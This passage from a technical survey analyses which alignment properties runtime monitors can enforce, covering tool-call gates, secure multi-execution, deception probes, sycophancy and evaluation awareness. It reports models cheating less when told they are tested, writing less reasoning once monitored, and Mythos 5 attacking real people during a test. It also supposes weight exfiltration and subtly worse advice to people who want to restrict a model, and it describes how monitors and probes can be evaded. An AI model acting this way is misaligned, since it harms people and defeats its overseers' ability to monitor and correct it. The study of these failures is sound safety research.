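### When the answers are random

Sampling makes the comparison harder. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 40% of runs when the user has an ordinary meeting and in 50% when she has an interview. An auditor could learn almost nothing about this difference from one run of each version, and would need nearly 390 runs of each to detect it 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 39,000 runs of each. Xu gives the general rule that detecting a difference of ε takes on the order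 of 1/ε² runs per version.

With access to the weights, the monitor can avoid sampling, because the network calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the assistant names the slot in a single token after fixed text, one forward pass per version gives the 40% and the 50% directly. The operator can then work out how much an offer reveals. If a colleague initially thought an interview and an ordinary meeting equally likely, an offer of slot 11 would raise their estimate of the chance of an interview to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. But if the model writes out its reasoning first, its choice may depend on what it wrote. There are too many possible texts to add up, so the monitor has to estimate the probabilities by sampling.

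The monitor also needs a rule for which differences count. When Xu's judges compared only the information the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared the whole answer, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean answers, mostly because the wording varied between runs.

Working systems already rerun agents for other purposes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes one step of a failed run and reruns the agent from there to estimate whether that step caused the failure. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to block instructions hidden in web pages or emails. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent on a version of the outside text with its commands weakened, and blocks the call if the second run does not propose a similar one. In the paper's tests, no fixed attack succeeded,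 but attacks adapted to the guard succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The guard roughly doubled token use.

AttriGuard copies the agent's earlier steps into the second run so that the two runs do not diverge. This copying could defeat a purpose check. If the assistant has already written "avoid slot 10 because of the interview" in its notes, the copied text still contains that reason after the calendar is changed.

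### Secure multi-execution

Finding a difference does not tell the monitor what to do about it, and the obvious response creates a new leak. Suppose the monitor compares each offer with the reference run and refuses to send any offer that differs:

| Reason for the busy slot | Original offer | Reference offer | If the monitor refuses on a mismatch | If it always sends the reference offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
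| Ordinary meeting | Slot 10 | Slot 10 | Slot 10 | Slot 10 |
| Confidential interview | Slot 11 | Slot 10 | Refusal | Slot 10 |

Because the refusal depends on the hidden reason, colleagues can learn as much from the refusal as they could from slot 11. Always sending the reference offer removes this dependence, so the monitor no longer needs to compare anything.

This is the principle of secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens (2010) developed for ordinary programs in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. The system runs one copy of the program for each level of secrecy. The public copy gets dummy values in place of secrets, and only that copy may produce public output. In one of their examples, code in a web page adds the text of a user's email to the address of an image, which sends the text to an outside site when the page requests the image. The public copy still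 makes this request, but the address contains a dummy value instead of the email text.

Devriese and Piessens proved, for a simple deterministic language, that every program run this way satisfies noninterference. They also proved that if a program already satisfied noninterference, and secret inputs did not affect whether it terminated, then any run that ends produces the same outputs as before. The method is therefore sound and transparent for those runs. No execution monitor can achieve this for noninterference, and *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) reports that every known method without false alarms runs a program more than once.

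Pandey and colleagues suggest the same approach for agents. One copy of the assistant could read the full calendar and talk only to the user, while another could read only the free and busy times and write to her colleagues. Sharing those times requires declassification, the deliberate release of selected information, and Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the original method to support it.

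Random sampling is much less of a problem here than in detection. The copy that writes to colleagues has no access to the reasons, so its probabilities cannot depend on them. Nobody has to estimate a difference from hundreds of runs. For this reason, Devriese and Piessens expected their method to work for nondeterministic programs, although they left the proof to later work.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With two levels, running the copies of most test programs one after the other at least doubled the time. Running them in parallel on two processor cores took only 2 to 25% longer but used 50 to 100% more memory. A language model can share its stored results between copies up to the first word that differs, but it has to process everything after that twice. For a long calendar near the start of a prompt, this nearly doubles the work, whereas a probe adds very little.

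An operator who needs only the message to colleagues can drop the copy that reads the full calendar and run the model once on a redacted calendar, with no activation monitor. *AgentSecBench* similarly identifies limiting what the model can see as the enforceable condition missing from prompt instructions.

Redaction prevents the assistant from using the reasons legitimately, for example to recognise that an ordinary meeting would be easier to move than an interview. The operator also has to find every place where the reason appears. Removing "interview" from the calendar achieves little if the assistant can search the user's email and the invitation is still in her inbox.

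## Which alignment properties can be enforced at runtime

Removing the interview from the calendar works because someone can specify in advance exactly what the assistant must not use. Many other aims for AI systems are harder to specify. The table classifies ten of them. "Inferred" marks a classification that follows from the definitions but is not stated for that aim in any of the papers.

| Aim | Formal class | Events needed | Can a monitor see and prevent them? | Best place for the monitor | Remaining gap |
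|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output that matches a fixed pattern | Safety | Text about to go out | Yes | Release gate | Paraphrases |
| No tool call after a stop order | Safety | Stop orders and tool calls | It sees both and can block the calls | Tool-call gate | Actions already under way |
| No detailed weapons help | Safety, for a single answer (inferred) | Release of harmful detail | It can block the release, but needs a classifier to recognise the detail | Probe and text classifier before release | Missed attacks, and help spread over many sessions |
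| Finishing the task | Liveness | Completion | It can often see completion but cannot force it | Outside the agent, with retries | The agent may never finish |
| Reporting obstacles by a deadline | Safety, but a clock tick completes the violation | Obstacles, reports, clock ticks | It sees the ticks but cannot stop them | Tool-call gate that can send a report itself | Obstacles that cause no visible error |
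| Saying only what the model believes | Safety if a belief counts as an event, otherwise 2-safety (inferred) | Statements and beliefs | It can block statements, but sees beliefs only through a probe | Activations, then the release gate | No agreed measure of belief |
| Answers that do not shift with the user's opinion | 2-safety (inferred) | Answers to one question under different opinions | Only by running the model again | A second run, or a prompt without the opinion | Opinions that contain evidence |
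| The same conduct whether or not the model thinks it is tested | 2-safety (inferred) | Conduct in both situations | Partly, because a staged "real" situation may look like a test | Paired runs before release, plus production records | Cues that nobody has noticed |
| A harm rate below a bound | Hyperproperty | Every harmful outcome | Often only after the harm | Records of the whole service | Future prompts may differ |
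| Having no hidden aim | None, if only behaviour counts (inferred) | The aim itself | No | Limits on actions, plus audits of internals | Aims pursued through permitted actions |

A monitor can enforce the ban on a fixed pattern exactly, as Frost's does. The rule against tool calls after a stop order needs only the two-state automaton from Schneider's file example, with the stop order replacing FileRead and a tool call replacing Send. Enforcement is exact if the user gives the order by pressing a button. If the user types "hang on, leave that for now", a classifier has to classify the message as a stop order or not. The gate cannot reverse a bank transfer that went through a second before the order, or end a background job that was already running and needs no further tool calls.

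A ban on weapons help is a safety property if it applies to each answer separately, because a violation is complete when the system releases a particular output. But a patient user can ask for one step per session. No single session breaks the rule, as with the secret split into shares, so the monitor has to link sessions to the same person.

### Four ways to word a deadline

Suppose an agent is moving a database and finds that a backup file is missing. Its operator wants to hear about this. The class of the rule, and the kind of monitor that can enforce it, depend on the wording:

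| Rule | What completes a violation | What can enforce it | What the wording gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually reports the missing file | Nothing in a finite run | No monitor that can only stop the agent | Any limit on the delay |
| The operator gets a report within five minutes | A clock tick | A monitor that can send a report itself | The agent's own account of the problem |
| The agent takes at most 20 more steps before it reports | A step | A monitor that can only stop the agent | The report, if the agent never writes one |
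| The agent delivers no final result before it reports | The delivery | A gate on the final result | Early warning |

These classifications are inferences too, though those for the clock and the step count follow what Schneider and Basin et al. wrote about waiting times. A monitor that can insert events can enforce the five-minute rule by sending the operator a message shortly before the time is up. If the agent tried to open a file and failed, the error message came back through a tool, so the monitor can report that the attempt failed at 14:02. If the obstacle is that some of the data looks wrong, no tool returns an error, and the agent may be the only one to have noticed.

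All four rules also need a test for what counts as a report. A simple test might accept "A few files needed attention", which doesn't identify the files or the problem.

Likewise, the liveness property "eventually finish the task" becomes a safety property when it is replaced with a limit such as "spend no more than 50 steps on the task." A monitor can enforce this limit by ending the run at step 50, even if the task is only half done.

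*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that acts before a deadline passes. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method converts timed rules like this into rules of the form "never reach a violation state". The monitor uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from one situation to another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

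In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead with a stricter threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. ProbGuard enforces the original rule only approximately, because it stops some runs that would have complied and misses violations to which its model of the agent assigns a low probability.

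### Checking the tool call

A tool call is the closest thing an AI agent has to a system call. Unlike an activation, it has a name and arguments, comes before its effect, and keeps the same meaning when the developer updates the model.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for rules about such calls. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, an operator may want the agent to send money freely to the user's family but to nobody else:

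- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: ask the user to approve it.

Other responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider. Some of these are what Ligatti and colleagues call edits.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's rules on three kinds of agent. Without AgentSpec, a household agent carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category; with it, the agent carried out none. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, so it can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. Self-driving cars given AgentSpec rules complied with the tested traffic laws in every run.

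Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. Two categories, with 58 attempts between them, were excluded because the code did not contain the expected flaw. AgentSpec flagged 333 of the other 364 attempts, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, about one in six. They had also written the rules from the test's own risk descriptions, so the result shows that the language can express such rules and that the gate applies them, but it is weaker evidence about risks that nobody listed.

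Rules that a language model wrote from a few examples are a better guide to that. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky code. For the household agent, 95.56% of the cases flagged by o1's rules were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. Its most worrying result comes from a study of agents that handle customer transactions. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The result supports Ray's warning that blocking a call changes what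 the agent tries next.

Writing the rules is also hard. On one benchmark in the survey, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

A gate on tool calls also has trouble when the same call can be right or wrong. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a command to delete the file with ID 13. The user may have asked for the cleanup, or an attacker may have hidden the instruction in a web page. To tell these cases apart, a monitor has to know which input the agent was following. Siu and colleagues point out that this information is not explicit anywhere and has to be inferred from the network's execution.

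This is where reading internals is most useful to an agent's operator. The probe by Ko and colleagues estimates whether an agent is about to follow hidden instructions, which is one of the facts that Siu and colleagues say is missing. A gate could prompt the user to confirm a deletion whenever the probe's score is high. The gate would still apply a definite rule to a definite event, and if the probe made a mistake, either the user would have to answer one extra question or the operator would miss one attack.

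The tool-call gate is the better place to enforce stop orders, spending limits, deadlines and any other rule the operator can write as a list of permitted calls. It doesn't help when a model only produces text, because the harm is then in the text. Catching dishonesty or help with weapons requires a monitor at the release gate, where activations are useful as evidence of what the text means or how the model came to write it. Properties that concern pairs of runs can't be enforced at either gate without a second run.

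### Whether a model believes what it writes

Suppose a model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia". This is an honest mistake if the model learned the wrong answer, and a lie if it learned "Canberra", unless the user asked it to play someone who is bad at geography. The text is the same in all three cases. If the trace contained an event for each belief, "release no statement the model believes to be false" would be a safety property that a small automaton could enforce, but producing those events is difficult.

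Researchers have studied deception probes extensively, and some recent results are encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model never puts into words. It compares four kinds of probe, each reading the residual stream at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. But training these probes requires labelled examples, so someone must first decide which answers count as lies.

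Deciding whether a reply is a lie usually requires a second run. In the data behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a model judges whether a statement is true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it gets right in another run with a different prompt. Honesty in this sense is a 2-safety property, and a probe trained on such labels generalises from pairs of runs to single runs, as the monitors of Oldfield and colleagues did.

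The label also assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it may not. One test tries to make a model lie about its identity by having it claim to be Qwen. According to the paper, the prompt normally seems to change what the model believes about itself, in which case the model is wrong but not lying. A probe trained to label such claims as deception would be learning to detect something other than deception.

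Asking the model about its answer afterwards may also distort the reading. A probe by Cooney and colleagues, for example, adds the question "Did you lie?" after the answer. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the words of a later question can change the model's state, so the reading may show what the model favours after the question rather than when it answered.

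*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh one that contained only the question and the answer. For 74 deceptive answers that Qwen gave under an instruction to state falsehoods, the average rating was 0.062 in the original conversation and 0.050 in the fresh one. So Qwen still treated its answers as false without the instruction. GLM's ratings on the same dataset were 0.08 to 0.15 higher in the fresh conversation.

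That is decent evidence that something like a belief persists across prompts in at least one model. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can read the belief independently of the model's outputs, because the ratings are also outputs. A model that lied consistently could give false ratings in the fresh conversation too.

Activations might provide a more independent measure. A truth probe is trained on plain true and false statements, so its training doesn't depend on the model lying or being honest. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies one to models role-playing people from the past. It warns that such a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which isn't quite belief. It also found a direction, nearly orthogonal to the truth direction, that distinguishes falsehoods people of the period believed from other falsehoods. A monitor that read only the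 truth direction would miss this distinction. Moving from plain text to a chat format shifted the truth probe's scores without changing its direction, so a threshold set on one format would be wrong for the other.

Dedicated lie detectors also have trouble with role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on characters who contradict the facts, and reports role-play failures and spurious correlations. The probes differed mainly in their training data. The largest training set had 129,776 responses, but its size did not resolve what its labels meant.

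Sometimes it may be wrong to look for a single belief. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, for reasons that did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Anyone writing a rule about what the model believes would need to decide whether its reasoning or its direct answer counts as the belief.

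A more convincing test of a belief probe would vary what the model has learned independently of what it says, as Sadhu and colleagues did with rules and cases. It would have to include honest mistakes, because a probe that only detects false statements would flag those too. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Cooney and colleagues similarly call for testing lie detectors on models that researchers can show hold information contradicting their statements. *Did you lie?* (2026) takes this approach, using models whose beliefs the researchers set out to verify. Until a probe passes such tests on the model in question, an operator can enforce "release no statement that scores below 0.3 on this probe", and should describe the rule in those words.

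### Answers that follow the user's opinion

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Suppose a tenant writes, "I think this contract lets me keep the deposit. Does it?" and the model agrees. The answer may be right. To find out whether her opinion influenced it, someone has to ask the same question with the opposite opinion. The rule has the same form as the purpose condition for the scheduling assistant:

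If two runs contain the same question and the same evidence, the model must reach the same verdict in both.

This is a 2-safety property if the model always picks the most likely token. The theorem about single runs also applies, so no monitor can detect a violation from one conversation without risking false alarms.

A serving system could apply the same remedy by removing the user's opinion, asking the model "Does this contract let the tenant keep the deposit?" and sending that answer. The opinion then cannot affect the answer, and nobody has to detect sycophancy. But opinions often come with evidence. If the user had written "I think it does, because the landlord signed an amendment in May", removing the whole sentence would also remove a relevant fact. A program has to separate the opinion from the evidence, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

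One kind of sycophancy can be detected in a single run. If the model says no, the tenant objects without giving a reason, and the model then says yes, the trace contains both verdicts. "Do not reverse a verdict unless the user has added a fact or an argument" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by withholding the reversal, though it needs a classifier to recognise new arguments. This conclusion also follows only from the definitions. The narrower rule does not cover the model's first answer, which may already have been determined by an opinion in the tenant's opening message.

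### Behaving the same when nobody is testing

People test models before release and hope the models will behave the same way afterwards. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property "evaluation invariance", meaning that the model behaves consistently whatever it believes about being tested. This property has the same form as the sycophancy rule, with signs of a test in place of the user's opinion.

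Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. It also cites an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

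The 96% figure measures how often the question of whether the model was being tested came up. The figure alone doesn't reveal a violation, because the model may behave the same way whether or not the question comes up. Detecting a violation requires comparing its behavior in the two cases.

In a small experiment from November, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. About 31 runs with the line and as many without it would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as Fable 5.2's, but confirming one as small as Fable 5.1's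 would take about 2,400 of each.

OpenAI got different results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable production situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and success moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may partly explain why the two findings differ, since peralice's line also gave the model a hint about what the benchmark measured. A tester who varies only the words "this is a test" could therefore miss most of the effect.

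This comparison has a weakness that the scheduling assistant's does not, because nobody can be sure that a model believes a staged situation is real. If it recognises both versions as tests, it can behave well in both and pass. Using production records, as Hsu and Arnesen's study does, avoids this problem, but two production tasks are rarely identical, so comparing them is less conclusive.

Reading a model's internals solves part of the problem. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit. In the result cheema cites, an internal sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. This is more informative than counting how often a model mentions tests, but it still describes one run and, as cheema complains, does not show which way the choice moved or how far.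 Researchers could find out by suppressing the signal with steering and running the model again, but that again requires a pair of runs.

An operator could instead make the two situations look alike, as redaction does, by adding peralice's line to every production prompt. This probably wouldn't keep cheating low for long, because a line that appears everywhere gives the model no information, and later training might teach the model to ignore it.

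### Keeping the rate of harm below a bound

The rule "at most one answer in 10,000 is harmful" concerns all of a system's runs, like the limit on average response time that Clarkson and Schneider use as an example. Unlike the rule about opinions, it doesn't become a safety property for any fixed number of runs. If an auditor finds one harmful answer among ten, the system may have 100,000 other possible runs that are harmless, so the auditor can't conclude from those ten that the overall rate is too high. This too is an inference from the definitions.

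An operator can get statistical evidence that harmful answers are rare. If *n* randomly chosen answers contain no harm, the rate of harmful answers is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean answers, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. This evidence applies to prompts like those in the sample, so it does not cover the different prompts an attacker chooses.

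A monitor can lower the rate of harmful answers without guaranteeing an upper bound on it. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and a probe catches 90% of those, the rate falls to one in 10,000, as long as the probe keeps catching 90%.

The operator can also restate the aim as a budget that stops all releases for the day once reviewers have confirmed 100 harmful answers. This is a safety property of the whole service's trace, and a gate can enforce it because the event that completes a violation is a release. For a service that gives a million answers a day, 100 is the same rate of one in 10,000. But the budget counts only the harm that reviewers find, and only when they find it. If a review takes a day, a bad update could cause thousands of harmful answers before the count reached 100. An attacker could also use the budget to shut the service down for everyone.

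### Hidden aims

Suppose two models give the same answers with the same probabilities to every possible prompt, but only one has a hidden aim. The models either both satisfy or both violate any rule about behaviour, including a rule about sets of runs. So if "no hidden aim" means something beyond behaviour, no monitor of outputs or tool calls can enforce it.

In practice, people worry about aims that will eventually affect what a model does. For example, a model might behave well until it can copy its own weights to another server. "Never copy the weights" is a safety property, and a tool-call gate is a good place to enforce it. But rules like this leave out much of the original concern, because somebody has to anticipate each dangerous action, and a model can pursue an aim using only permitted actions, for instance by giving slightly worse advice to people who want to restrict it.

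Probes might detect a model's aim before the model acts on it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tests this with two equally hostile versions of a model. In the main experiment, which uses Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The probe clearly separates one hostile version from the ordinary model, but not the other, which rationalises its hostility.

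The result makes sense if the probe responds to a conflict between a model's aims and the aims it presents. A "fanatic", in the title's terms, has no such conflict, so a probe for concealment can miss models that would defend their aims if asked. A gate on tool calls treats models that hide their aims and models that defend them the same way, because it checks only what they try to do.
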